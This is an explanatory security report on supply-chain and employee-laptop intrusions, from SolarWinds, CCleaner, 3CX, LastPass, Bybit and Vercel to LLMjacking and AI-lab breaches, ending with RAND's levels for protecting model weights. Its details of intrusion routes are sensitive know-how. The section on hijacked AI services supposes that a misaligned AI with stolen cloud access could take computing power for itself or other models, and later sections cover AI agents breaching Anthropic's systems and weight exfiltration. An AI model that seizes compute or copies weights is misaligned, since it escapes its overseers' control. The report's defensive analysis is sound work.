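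The White House count of nine agencies and 100 companies is higher than SolarWinds' "fewer than 100", but the two may have counted different things. SolarWinds counted only customers hacked through its product. According to ChannelE2E, Brandon Wales, then acting director of CISA, said in January 2021 that about 30% of the campaign's victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds. If the White House total included such victims in the same proportion, about 76 of the 109 would have been SolarWinds customers, which fits the company's estimate. But Neuberger did not break down her total, and she may have meant only victims of the update. In that case, the two figures are rough estimates, made three months apart, of a number close to 100. Netresec's estimate is also close to 100, since 0.5% of 18,000 is 90.

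### What the 0.6% measures

One hundred customers out of 18,000 is about 0.6%, but this figure doesn't show that the victims' defences stopped the attackers from using the other footholds.

The 0.6% is the share of customers the intruders chose to pursue, not the share of break-in attempts that succeeded. Some of the 17,900 other customers never had a working backdoor. At most of the rest, the backdoor checked in, but the intruders left it waiting or shut it down and did not try to get any further.

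A conversion rate would measure how often the intruders succeeded among the victims they tried to exploit, but public sources give neither the number of attempts nor the number of successes. SolarWinds' estimate counts customers whose servers communicated with the intruders, even if the intruders did little afterward, and Netresec's list shows which victims they selected but not how far they got. The 0.6% would be the same whether they reached the mail at 80 of 100 selected victims, a conversion rate of 80%, or at ten, a rate of 10%.

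Even a known conversion rate would be hard to apply to the customers the intruders didn't pursue. The intruders picked networks for their value, and valuable networks are often better defended than average. But they may also have dropped some networks because of the security software the check-in revealed, which would make the ones they pursued easier targets than average.

### Objections to the precedent

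The SolarWinds attack shows how much intruders can do from a privileged server, but it is weak evidence about office laptops. SolarWinds' Orion software ran on servers that monitored the rest of the network, and CISA notes that administrators commonly gave it "pervasive privileges" for that purpose. It also used many highly privileged accounts. An intruder on such a server starts close to the systems that control everyone's access, while an intruder on a salesperson's laptop would first have to find a route to those systems, and at a well-organised company there might not be one.

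CISA found that in some cases the intruders had got in by other means: guessing passwords, trying common passwords on many accounts, or using poorly protected administrator credentials that worked from the internet. Some of these victims did not use Orion, and others used it but showed no sign that the intruders had exploited it. Wales said that nobody should think of the intrusions as "the SolarWinds campaign".

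This weakens the case for mass footholds. The group might have reached many of the same agencies without the update, though probably more slowly. Public reports seldom establish which route led to which stolen mailbox, but the method of forging logins evidently worked from several starting points. It required administrator rights in the victim's network, however the intruders got them.

Two other hijacked programs, CCleaner and 3CX, ran on ordinary desktop computers and so come closer to the case of an office program.

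### CCleaner

CCleaner is a popular program for tidying up personal computers. Intruders got into the build server of its maker, Piriform, between March and July 2017. They already had access when the security company Avast bought Piriform on 18 July, much as an intruder was already inside Affirmed Networks when Microsoft bought it. According to Cisco Talos, the security research group of the equipment maker Cisco, the altered version of CCleaner was available from 15 August to 12 September and carried a valid signature.

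The exact counts come from the intruders' database. Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* reports that 2.27 million computers had the altered version of CCleaner and that 1,646,536 of them contacted the intruders' server. Each sent details such as the computer's name, its installed software and the programs it was running. Only 40 computers, about one in 57,000 of those with the altered version, received a second program, which could download more programs.

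Early reports gave a lower number because Cisco Talos had found 20 such machines in a copy of the database that covered only four days. Security Boulevard's *40 Enterprise Computers Infected with Second-Stage CCleaner Malware* (2017) explains that the server ran out of space and the intruders rebuilt the database after saving the old records on another server. Avast obtained these records with the help of US law enforcement, and they are complete except for a gap of about 40 hours.

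The database also shows that the intruders kept a list of technology and telecommunications companies to target, and changed it as they saw which companies' computers were checking in. They seem to have removed two companies from the list after the second program reached them. Someone logged in to the main server 83 times to maintain it, rarely on Saturdays and hardly ever on Sundays, which led Avast to suspect that the work was someone's regular job.

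Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018) found no evidence that any of the 40 computers had received a further program. However, Avast found a tool for full remote control on four of Piriform's own computers, where it had been recording keystrokes since April 2017. Avast believes the intruders meant to use the same tool on customers, but could not tell whether they intended it for all 40 computers, a few of them or none.

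The intruders may have run out of time. Piriform replaced the altered version after four weeks, and Avast made the incident public on 18 September. In the SolarWinds attack, the hands-on work had hardly begun four weeks after the update went out.

The tiny percentage is also weak evidence about companies, because CCleaner is a consumer product. Most of the 2.27 million computers probably belonged to people at home, who didn't interest the intruders. A hijacked update to a program that people use mainly at work would give intruders far more computers worth investigating.

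### 3CX

3CX makes a program for phone calls over the internet. In late March 2023 the company disclosed that the Windows and Mac versions both contained malicious code. 3CX had more than 600,000 customers and 12 million users in total, according to Krebs on Security (2023), but MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* notes that only some of the systems were affected. There is no public count of infected machines like the one for CCleaner.

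On the infected machines, the altered program installed an infostealer that sent the intruders information about the computer and its browsing history. Browsing history is a much better guide to a person's job than a network's name, since it may show which internal systems the person uses. Very few machines then received a full backdoor. The security company Kaspersky had found it on one computer a week before the wider attack became public. *Not just an infostealer* (2023), published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, reports that the backdoor was on fewer than ten machines in the company's data and that the intruders were especially interested in cryptocurrency companies. That count leaves out machines without Kaspersky's software, so the true number may be higher.

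Investigators linked the intruders to North Korea, which made theft of cryptocurrency a likely motive. But in April 2023 a Mandiant analyst said the firm had not yet seen the intruders profit directly from the intrusions, according to Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*. Mandiant expected to find many more victims.

How the intruders got into 3CX is better evidence about endpoints than anything they are known to have done to its customers. 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* describes the steps of the break-in.

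1. In 2022 a 3CX employee installed X_TRADER, a program for financial trading, on a personal computer. It came from the website of its maker, Trading Technologies, with a valid signature, although the company had reportedly retired it in 2020. The installer contained malware.
2. The malware gave the intruders administrator rights on the computer. Mandiant believes that they then stole the employee's 3CX login.
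3. Two days after infecting the computer, they used the login to enter the 3CX network through its VPN.
4. They collected more credentials, moved from machine to machine and eventually gained control of the build systems for both the Windows and the Mac versions.

The attackers stole a login from one infected home computer, which the employer did not own. The login still worked on the company's VPN, and through it they reached systems whose output went to hundreds of thousands of organisations. The attack did not start from a management server with unusual privileges.

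Nobody knows how many other people installed the altered X_TRADER or what the intruders tried on their computers, so the 3CX breach can't be used to estimate how often an installation led to a further breach. Zero Day reports that it was unclear whether anyone besides the 3CX employee had downloaded it. Trading Technologies also objected to the description of the case as one supply-chain attack leading to another, because it had never supplied software to 3CX. The objection is more about the label than about how the intruders got in, but it does mean that vetting suppliers would not have been enough to protect 3CX.

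### Machines infected and victims pursued

In all three cases, the intruders infected many computers, looked at which ones had checked in, and pursued only a few. Only the SolarWinds intruders are known to have gained much from the company's customers, and they had both the most privileged starting point and the most time before discovery. The table's figures count different things: customer organisations for SolarWinds, individual computers for CCleaner, and machines visible to one security company for 3CX.

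| | Installs | Selected victims | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds Orion, 2020 | Fewer than 18,000 customers, based on downloads | Fewer than 100 customers, according to SolarWinds | Forged logins and stolen email, including government mail, though the intruders entered some victims by other routes |
| CCleaner, 2017 | 2.27 million computers, of which 1,646,536 checked in | 40 computers | No further program found on the 40 |
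| 3CX, 2023 | No public count; 12 million people used the company's products | Fewer than ten machines in Kaspersky's data | A full backdoor, with cryptocurrency companies a particular target; no direct profit seen by April 2023 |

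## From an employee's machine to the cloud console

The intruders behind the hijacked updates started with many machines and looked for the few worth pursuing. At LastPass, Safe and Vercel, the known route ran from one or two people's computers into a company's cloud systems. These three cases give more detail about what happens after an intruder has found the right person.

### Four kinds of authority over a cloud account

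A cloud provider checks each request against a list of what the sender is allowed to do. A request can come from a person using the console or from a program that presents a key, so an intruder who copies the right key may never need to open the console.

Large providers define thousands of separate permissions, but they fall roughly into four kinds of authority.

| Authority | What it allows | Who normally holds it |
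|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Copying files, databases and backups | Engineers and analysts, for the data they work on; backup programs |
| Running workloads | Starting rented computers and AI models, and changing the programs that customers use | Engineers, and the automatic tools that install new versions |
| Changing permissions | Creating accounts and keys, and deciding what each may do | A few administrators |
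| Deleting the account | Closing the account and losing what it holds | Whoever has the owner's login, such as the root user at AWS |

At the outage-planning company, the engineer can read data and run programs in the test systems, the administrator can change permissions, and the company keeps the root user's password in a safe.

An intruder who can change permissions can usually grant themselves most of the others, and even read-only access to files may expose a key that allows more. An intruder can also ruin a company by deleting its databases and their backups, without closing its account. An AI lab that keeps its model weights in a rented cloud depends on the same kinds of permission to protect them.

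### LastPass: an engineer's home computer

LastPass stores its customers' passwords in encrypted vaults, which only the customer's master password can open. In 2022 it kept a backup of its customer database, including the vaults, in Amazon's cloud storage. To read the backup, an intruder needed an AWS access key and the key that encrypted the backup. LastPass kept the encryption key in its source code in encrypted form, so the intruder also needed a third key to decrypt it.

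The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the fullest account of how an intruder got all three. It describes these steps.

1. An intruder compromised a software developer's company laptop, entered the development systems behind the developer's own completed login and copied 14 of about 200 collections of source code. These contained the encrypted backup key.
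2. On 12 August 2022, an intruder got into a senior engineer's home desktop through a version of Plex, a media streaming program, that had a known flaw.
3. Malware recorded the engineer's LastPass master password. A stolen cookie, which marked the computer as trusted, got the intruder past the second factor.
4. The engineer's work vault held the AWS access key and the decryption key.
5. Between 19 August and 22 September, the intruder copied the backup.

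Only four employees had the decryption key in their vaults. Karim Toubba, the company's chief executive, reported that the intruder used information from the first theft to choose targets for the second (Toubba, 2023, *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions*). The ICO, however, has seen no evidence confirming that the same person or group carried out both thefts.

LastPass was already investigating. On 11 August, the developer's account had set off an automatic alert by trying to use permission-changing commands it wasn't authorized to use. The company replaced the exposed keys that were readable in the source code, and by 18 August it had also replaced its AWS access keys. On 20 August, the intruder exported the contents of the engineer's vault, presumably including the new access keys. LastPass had not replaced the backup's encryption key because it believed the stolen copy was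 still unreadable. Replacing that key would probably have stopped the attack, since the intruder had taken the old one from development systems that LastPass was rebuilding.

The next alerts came on 15 and 22 October, when the intruder again tried things outside the account's normal activity. The first warning went to an email list where all but one address belonged to staff of GoTo, the business LastPass was separating from. The LastPass security team did not hear about it until 2 November, 82 days after the intruder got into the engineer's computer and almost six weeks after the copying ended. All the alerts the ICO describes came from attempts to do something unusual, and it mentions none from the month in which the intruder copied the backup with valid keys.

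The intruder took the email addresses of about 1.6 million people in the UK and the encrypted vaults of 1.2 million. The ICO fined LastPass £1.2 million but saw no evidence that anyone had read the vaults. TechRadar's *ICO levies £1.2 million fine against LastPass* reports that researchers have linked a series of six-figure cryptocurrency thefts to the breach. Both could be true, because LastPass warned that an intruder might guess weak master passwords, and a thief who did so would leave no trace at LastPass.

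According to the ICO, LastPass should have restricted such vaults to computers it managed. Employees already needed a company laptop to connect to the internal network, but they could open their work vaults, with the keys inside, in a browser on any computer. The ICO thinks the restriction would have greatly reduced the risk but not eliminated it, because the developer in the first theft was using a company laptop. It also criticised LastPass for letting employees open their personal and work vaults with one password. With separate passwords, the intruder would have had to wait for the engineer to open the work vault on the infected computer.

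### Safe and Bybit: a developer's laptop

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, required several people to sign each transfer out of its main reserves. They prepared and signed these transfers with Safe{Wallet}, a web service run by another company, Safe.

On 4 February 2025, intruders compromised a Safe developer's laptop, according to the preliminary findings in heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* says the developer fell for a deceptive approach. The intruders then took session tokens for Safe's AWS account, which let them bypass the second authentication factor, according to a Safe statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025).

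CryptoSlate's *Safe's internal investigation reveals developer's laptop breach led to Bybit hack* reports that Safe's developers had to repeat the second-factor check every 12 hours, which limited how long a stolen session would last. The intruders tried to register their own device for this check and failed, so they could work only while the developer's sessions were active. They still altered files in Safe's cloud storage that formed part of the website Bybit used.

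On 21 February, 17 days after the intruders compromised the laptop, Bybit's signers approved a transfer that looked routine but sent about $1.5 billion to the thieves. The Wilson Center calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft to date, and the FBI attributes it to TraderTraitor, a group linked to the North Korean state. Safe did not hold the stolen money, but the intruders only needed authority to change a program that Bybit trusted.

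Two controls might have prevented the theft. Safe could have required a second employee, on another computer, to approve any change to the live website. Bybit's signers could have checked the details of the transfer on a device that did not rely on Safe's website. Having several signers added little protection if they all relied on the same altered page.

The public account of the break-in has gaps. The intruders deleted their malware and the laptop's command history. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* quotes Changpeng Zhao, former head of the exchange Binance, complaining that Safe's first statement was vague and did not explain how the intruders got into the machine.

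### Vercel: another company's employee

Vercel runs websites and applications for other companies and stores the settings their programs need, including passwords and keys. In April 2026 it disclosed that an intruder had read some customers' settings. The intrusion began at Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool a Vercel employee used.

According to a timeline by the security company TrendAI, an infostealer infected a Context.ai employee's computer in about February 2026 and took credentials and tokens. In about March, the intruder entered Context.ai's AWS systems and copied the tokens that let the company's tool act in users' Google accounts, including the Vercel employee's work account. TrendAI treats these steps as confirmed, citing Context.ai's bulletin.

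Vercel (2026) confirms the rest of the route. The intruder used the access gained at Context.ai to take over the employee's Google account, and through it reached the employee's Vercel account. From there the intruder moved into an internal environment and decrypted customers' settings. Vercel considered the intruder highly sophisticated because of their speed and detailed knowledge of its product.

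About two months passed between the infection at Context.ai and Vercel's announcement on 19 April. That announcement may not have been the first warning. Trend Micro lists one customer's report that OpenAI had told them on 10 April about a leaked key.

Vercel has not said how many customers were affected. It described a "limited subset" and, after further investigation, a small number of additional accounts. Its checks found no tampering with the software packages it publishes, so the intruder does not seem to have used Vercel to reach its customers' customers. The company closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after announcing it.

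Customers could already mark a setting as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading its value afterwards. This evidently limited the damage, since Vercel reports the theft only of settings without that mark. Vercel has since introduced stronger defaults. A rule that an administrator must approve any outside program before employees connect it to their work accounts would have been a barrier earlier in the attack. Vercel warned other organisations to look for the Context.ai program because the compromise might have affected hundreds of the program's users.

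### How many employees could have been the way in

All three intrusions exploited checks that could not distinguish the intruder from the legitimate user. Amazon's storage accepted valid keys, Bybit's signing process relied on Safe's website, and Google accepted a token for a program that the employee had approved.

In at least two of the cases, the intruder also started on a machine that the victim's strongest security controls did not cover. LastPass did not manage the engineer's home desktop, and Vercel had no authority over computers at Context.ai. Safe has not published details of how it protected its developer's laptop.

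The employees involved seem to have had unusual authority, though the evidence varies. At LastPass, the engineer was one of four with the decryption key. *Compromised Developer's Laptop at the Center of $1,400,000,000 Bybit Heist* (Rokhy, 2025) reports a statement in which Safe described its developer as one of the few employees with higher access. Vercel does not describe its employee's job or say how many colleagues had similar access.

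The LastPass figure of four covers only the second theft. For the first, the intruder could have gone through any developer with access to the same source code, which may have been a much larger group. At Vercel, the intruder could have entered through any employee who had enough access and had connected a vulnerable outside program to a work account.

Reducing the number of people with powerful access lowers the risk from ordinary infections. Suppose each engineer has a 2% chance per year of picking up malware whose operator knows how to exploit the engineer's access. If 40 engineers hold the key to a company's backups, the chance that at least one is infected that year is about 55%. With four engineers, it is about 8%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that infections are independent.

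That assumption fails if an intruder hijacks an update to a program that all the engineers use. The intruder would then be on all four computers, and the small number of key holders would only make it harder for the intruder to work out which computers mattered. A hijacked update to an office program might not have reached the LastPass engineer's home desktop, but it could have reached any work computer where the engineer opened the same vault.

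Like the 3CX break-in, these cases can't be used to estimate how often an infected engineer's computer leads to a wider break-in, because infections that went no further would rarely produce a public report.

### Hijacked AI services

Intruders with stolen access to a company's cloud account can copy data, as at LastPass, or rob the company's customers, as at Safe. They can also use the account's computing power and leave the victim to pay for it. For years the usual example was cryptojacking, which means using other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Since 2024, criminals have also used victims' accounts to run large language models, which the security company Sysdig and others call LLMjacking.

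Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) draws on incidents that Mandiant investigated. The most common way in was a stolen or exposed cloud credential, such as a developer key or a live session token, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that in several cases the victim had never used the provider's AI models, and the intruder switched them on. Doing this requires permission to run workloads, but not necessarily to read any of the company's data.

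Some victims' bills grew by more than $100,000 in a day. In one case, the intruders sent over 500,000 requests to a model in less than eight hours, or more than 17 a second. In another, a criminal service ran up a bill of almost $1 million for one company while selling its customers unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month. The service would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions at that price to cover the bill itself.

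Criminals have begun to specialise in this trade. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how some groups break in and others combine the stolen access and resell it. Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking. This market gives ordinary developer keys a resale value they lacked a few years ago, even if the keys give no access to secrets.

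Companies that store other companies' keys are therefore attractive targets. On 30 October 2026, the hosting company Northflank told customers to assume that an intruder had decrypted all their stored settings. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying that users had reported unauthorised use of their AI keys. Northflank's engineers first acted to block the intruder 19 minutes after an alert, but this could not cancel keys already copied. Two days later, Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies' software, disclosed that an intruder had read some customers' settings (Allam (2026), in *Security Disclosure*). Arghire's *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (2026) connects such breaches with the theft of AI access.

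Some intruders run their own AI models in a victim's cloud instead of using a commercial service. Google suspects that an espionage group linked to China has done this, using the victims' computing power and reducing outside monitoring (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*). A commercial AI provider can look for misuse and close an account, but only the victim and the cloud provider can notice a model running on the victim's rented computers. A misaligned AI with stolen cloud access could obtain computing power in the same way, for itself or for other models. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports another case, in which criminals used a breached cloud as the base for AI agents that took thousands of credentials in under six hours.

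### Spending limits and billing alarms

A billing alarm alerts a company after its costs pass a threshold, but somebody still has to stop the spending. At $100,000 a day, a victim loses about $4,200 an hour. If the billing figures arrive four hours late and the person responsible takes another four hours to act, the victim loses about $33,000.

A spending limit works even when everyone is asleep. If the provider refused all AI requests after the first $1,000 each day, the intruder could cost the company no more than that per day. Google also recommends quotas for each model and keys that work only with particular models, according to Sugue. The outage-planning company could set the quota to zero for every model it doesn't use. Any attempt to switch one on would then be a useful warning, which Google advises companies to treat as a critical security incident.

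Limits can stop a company's legitimate service on a busy day. They also do little against an intruder who can change them. One intruder in Google's report created and deleted short-lived accounts while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the activity was costing. Someone with that much authority may also be able to raise a quota, so whoever controls the limits should not be the person whose key they restrict.

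Neither measure would have prevented the worst losses at LastPass, Safe or Vercel. The intruders there wanted data or other people's money, and copying a backup or changing a few files would add a barely noticeable amount to a large company's bill.

### Temporary privileges

Under a system of temporary privileges, an engineer normally has no access to production. To fix a fault, the engineer requests access, which the system grants for a limited time, perhaps an hour, and then removes. An intruder on the engineer's laptop at any other time has no production access to use.

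Suppose 40 engineers each need production access for two hours in a 40-hour working week. With permanent access, an intruder who reaches any of their laptops can get into production immediately. With temporary access, only two engineers on average have it at any moment of the working day, so an intruder on one random laptop has a 5% chance of finding it active. But the intruder can wait, and the engineer will probably ask for access within a week. An intruder on all 40 laptops would seldom have to wait.

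Safe's 12-hour session limit worked on a similar principle. It seems to have kept the intruders dependent on the developer's laptop, but it did not prevent the theft. At LastPass, replacing the access keys did not help because the intruder could get into the vault that held them. Short-lived keys are of little use if an intruder can get into the place where employees collect new ones.

### A second approver and separate accounts

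If dangerous actions require a second person's approval, an intruder can't carry them out with one stolen session. The rule suits rare actions, such as granting administrator rights or deleting backups, better than everyday work, where approvers would soon agree to everything. Bybit's experience suggests that the approvers also need independent information. If the second person looks at the same altered screen as the first, or works on a computer that the same intruder controls, the second approval is not an independent check.

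Separate cloud accounts for development and production limit what one person's credentials give access to. This helped LastPass at first, because its development systems held no customer data. Toubba also reports that neither theft involved unauthorised access to production systems.

LastPass ran its live service in its own data centres, but the intruder got the customer data from the cloud backup, using a key from the development systems. Separation therefore has to cover backups and keys as well as live systems. A company also needs a copy of its data in an account where its everyday administrators cannot delete it, so that an intruder who takes over an administrator's session cannot destroy both the data and the means of restoring it.

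## From an employee's machine to an AI lab's model weights

Engineers at an AI lab use code repositories, cloud accounts and browser sessions much like those at LastPass and Safe, so an intruder on one of their laptops could try the same routes. A lab has at least four things worth stealing and tends to keep them in different places, so how much the intruder would gain depends on which part of the lab the route leads to.

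| Prize | Where labs tend to keep it | Who can reach it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business records | Sales, personnel and IT software, often from outside suppliers | Staff in those departments, and some suppliers | Extort the lab, or write convincing messages to its staff and customers |
| Research secrets | Source code, documents, chat messages, test systems and people's memories | Most researchers and engineers | Build a similar model sooner and more cheaply |
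| Software-signing keys | The systems that build the lab's apps, and sometimes its code stores | Engineers who release apps, and their automatic tools | Make a malicious program look like the lab's own |
| Model weights | Servers in data centres, with occasional copies elsewhere | A small number of authorised staff, and the programs that run the model | Run the model without the lab's restrictions |

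Research secrets are harder to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that these secrets aren't contained in a single file, and that someone can reveal some of them in a short conversation or by leaving a screen in view. RAND noted in 2024 that a model's architecture, for example, is far smaller than the weights, so it can be stolen over a network or memorized by an engineer. It also noted that many more people need to know the architecture.

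Most people who use a model never need to read the file containing its weights, which makes it easier for a lab to keep the weights in one place. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, though labs would increasingly confine them to data centres. An attacker who got into such a laptop would have direct access to the weights, the lab's most valuable asset.

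Compromising most other machines gets an intruder much less. When RAND asked experts how feasible various attacks on weights were, it counted an attack as a success only if it brought the intruder closer to the weights. Running code on "a random company device with no useful permissions" did not count. RAND also listed 38 kinds of attack, many of which need no office computer, such as bribing an employee, tapping a line or breaking into the building.

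### The OpenAI staff forum

In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. Cade Metz's New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* made the breach public in July 2024. According to Metz's sources, the intruder did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

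OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the intrusion in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, later argued in a memo to the board that the company was doing too little to keep foreign spies from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident before he joined.

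Metz does not explain how the intruder got in, so the breach may not have involved an employee's computer. But the forum was for employee discussion, so a session stolen from an ordinary researcher's laptop would presumably have given access too. Compromising one such laptop may be enough to steal research secrets of this kind.

### Malware on two OpenAI computers

On 11 May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP put malicious code into TanStack, a free collection of components for building web applications. Programmers download such components, called packages, from public online libraries, and their tools often fetch new versions automatically. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that there were 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages, and that the wider campaign compromised more than 170 packages that day.

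The malware reached two OpenAI employees' computers and then some of the internal code repositories they could open, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). It copied a limited number of credentials from the repositories, but no code or other information. OpenAI isolated the affected systems, ended users' sessions, replaced every credential in those repositories and brought in an outside forensic firm. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the stolen credentials or got any further, and no evidence of harm to customers' data, its production systems or its intellectual property.

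OpenAI published this on 13 May, two days after the attack on TanStack, so it had had little time to investigate. CircleCI took almost two weeks to learn that it had an intruder. OpenAI was in a better position because it knew which two machines had the malware, and other people had already described what the malware did.

OpenAI had also begun to fix the weakness. In late March, an attack on another package, Axios, had affected a certificate OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps. The company responded with stricter settings, including a waiting period before its machines would install newly published packages. It was introducing the settings in phases, which left the remaining machines exposed to any attack that reached many developers at once. The two computers did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI believes would have prevented the download.

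This is the closest public precedent for an attack that gets into a lab through an employee's machine. It began on employees' machines and used their own access to go one step further. But the malware took credentials from many organisations, and there is no sign in either account that its operators wanted OpenAI's models in particular.

### What a signing key adds to a foothold

The repositories also held certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Apple, Windows and Android devices. OpenAI writes that the attack "impacted" its signing keys but does not say whether the thieves copied them. SecurityWeek refers to stolen certificates. OpenAI decided to replace all the certificates.

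With OpenAI's key, an intruder could sign a malicious program that computers would accept as a genuine copy of ChatGPT. Everyone who installed it would give the intruder access to another computer. An intruder who started on one programmer's computer could therefore get into many other companies without accessing the weights.

An intruder who has only the key would still have to trick people into installing the fake program, which is why OpenAI warned its users about unexpected installers that arrive by email, advertisement or chat. An intruder who also controlled the lab's update system could send the program to every user as a trusted update, as happened to SolarWinds' customers.

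A Mac also blocks an app by default unless Apple has examined and approved it, a process called notarisation. OpenAI worked with Apple to prevent new approvals under the old certificate, and found nothing unexpected among the approvals already given. The company could therefore wait until 12 June to revoke the certificate. Revoking it at once might have stopped people from installing the genuine apps or opening them for the first time. OpenAI said it would act sooner if it saw signs of misuse.

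### Cathedral's agents at Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into some of Anthropic's business systems. The agents got in through weaknesses in third-party software that Anthropic uses, not through an employee's laptop. Cathedral did the testing under an Anthropic programme that rewards outsiders for finding such flaws.

Most of what is public comes from a draft of Cathedral's report, which The Washington Post obtained, and from Anthropic's reply. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) and *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describe where the two companies differ.

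| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Less than 12 hours | Several days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software came first |
| What the agents reached | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, some of them about advanced models | A "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and basic account records |
| Cathedral's conduct | It kept access to data to a minimum | It broke the programme's rules by not disclosing all of its testing |
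| Importance | A "wake-up call" for every company in America | Cathedral overstated the implications for national security |

The claims about time are compatible. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* explains that the 12 hours cover only the search that succeeded. The dispute about importance is harder to settle, and both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. Cathedral, valued at $1.4 billion, sells AI-driven security, and Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data.

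Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, according to a statement quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Anthropic shut off the access "the same day", which could mean the day of the first warning or the day of Cathedral's report. Anthropic has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws.

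Anthropic says that the agents did not reach Claude users' conversations, source code or model weights, and Cathedral does not claim otherwise in any of these press accounts. But Slack messages about advanced models may well contain research secrets. If Cathedral's description is right, its agents found some of the lab's research discussion through the lab's business software. An intruder on the laptop of an employee who uses the same systems could probably have read much of it through the employee's sessions.

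Research secrets can also leak in other ways. Yildirim reports that a so-called ethical hack of OpenAI in September 2026 exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts. Anyone who discusses work with a chatbot leaves a written record of it in their account. Separately, a former OpenAI engineer is accused of hiding a recording device in a restricted conference room, and the FBI is looking into whether the engineer meant to offer information to the Saudi government. A hidden microphone could record discussions of research plans without access to any computer, but it could not copy model weights.

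### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels (SLs) for how well a lab protects its weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources. Each level describes the protection a lab needs against one of these groups and includes all the protections of the levels below.

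| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, records of access, encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights only on servers, hardware keys for sensitive actions, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by more than one person, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
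| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, no other devices nearby |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Requirements that experts are still working out in detail |

RAND presents these lists as guidance, not a complete standard. Its experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do but agreed much less about what states can do, so the requirements for the upper levels are more uncertain.

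SL2 and SL3 make the most difference to an intruder on an office laptop. SL2 takes the weights off the laptop but does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level. SL3 covers them, and RAND notes that the same measures hinder an outsider who poses as an employee or takes over an employee's device. A lab at SL3 has to plan for any researcher being a thief, and if it does this well, an intruder who controls a researcher's laptop can do no more than a dishonest researcher could.

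RAND's 2026 report applies five similar levels to research secrets. RAND thinks most frontier developers may already follow many of the practices in the lower levels.

### Between a researcher's laptop and the weights

Suppose a researcher at an SL3 lab wants to test how well an unreleased model answers chemistry questions. The request must pass several controls.

1. The lab checks that the researcher belongs to the small group with permission to work on the model. Most employees do not.
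2. The researcher sends the questions through a program that passes them to the model and returns the answers. The program offers no way to copy the weights.
3. If the work requires more sensitive access, somebody else has to approve it.
4. Software and security staff watch for unusual requests.

An intruder on this laptop could pose as the researcher and query the model until the session ended or someone noticed. That could be very useful to a spy who wanted to know what the model can do. But the intruder would not have a copy of the model and would depend on the lab's servers for every answer.

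A second person's approval adds little if a hijacked update has given the intruder access to both employees' laptops. SL3 therefore includes dedicated devices for the weights and for the data that protects them, which would keep out a hijacked office program if the lab installed no office software on them. RAND also wants the programs that handle weights to contain as little outside code as possible, and only code that is well established and highly trusted. That rule would keep ordinary web components like TanStack's out of these programs.

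A lab cannot disconnect the servers that run its models, because customers use them over the internet, but it can limit how much data the servers send out. Answers to customers are short, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the lab allows 10 gigabytes out a day. Even an intruder who could use the whole allowance would need 200 days to copy the weights. With a 2% chance of discovery each day, the intruder would have less than a 2% chance of finishing unnoticed. A description of the architecture, by contrast, might fit into a single email. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, warn that compression weakens the protection that file size provides.

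At SL4 the limit is built into the hardware. An intruder with administrator rights on the server could probably raise a software limit, but not a hardware one.

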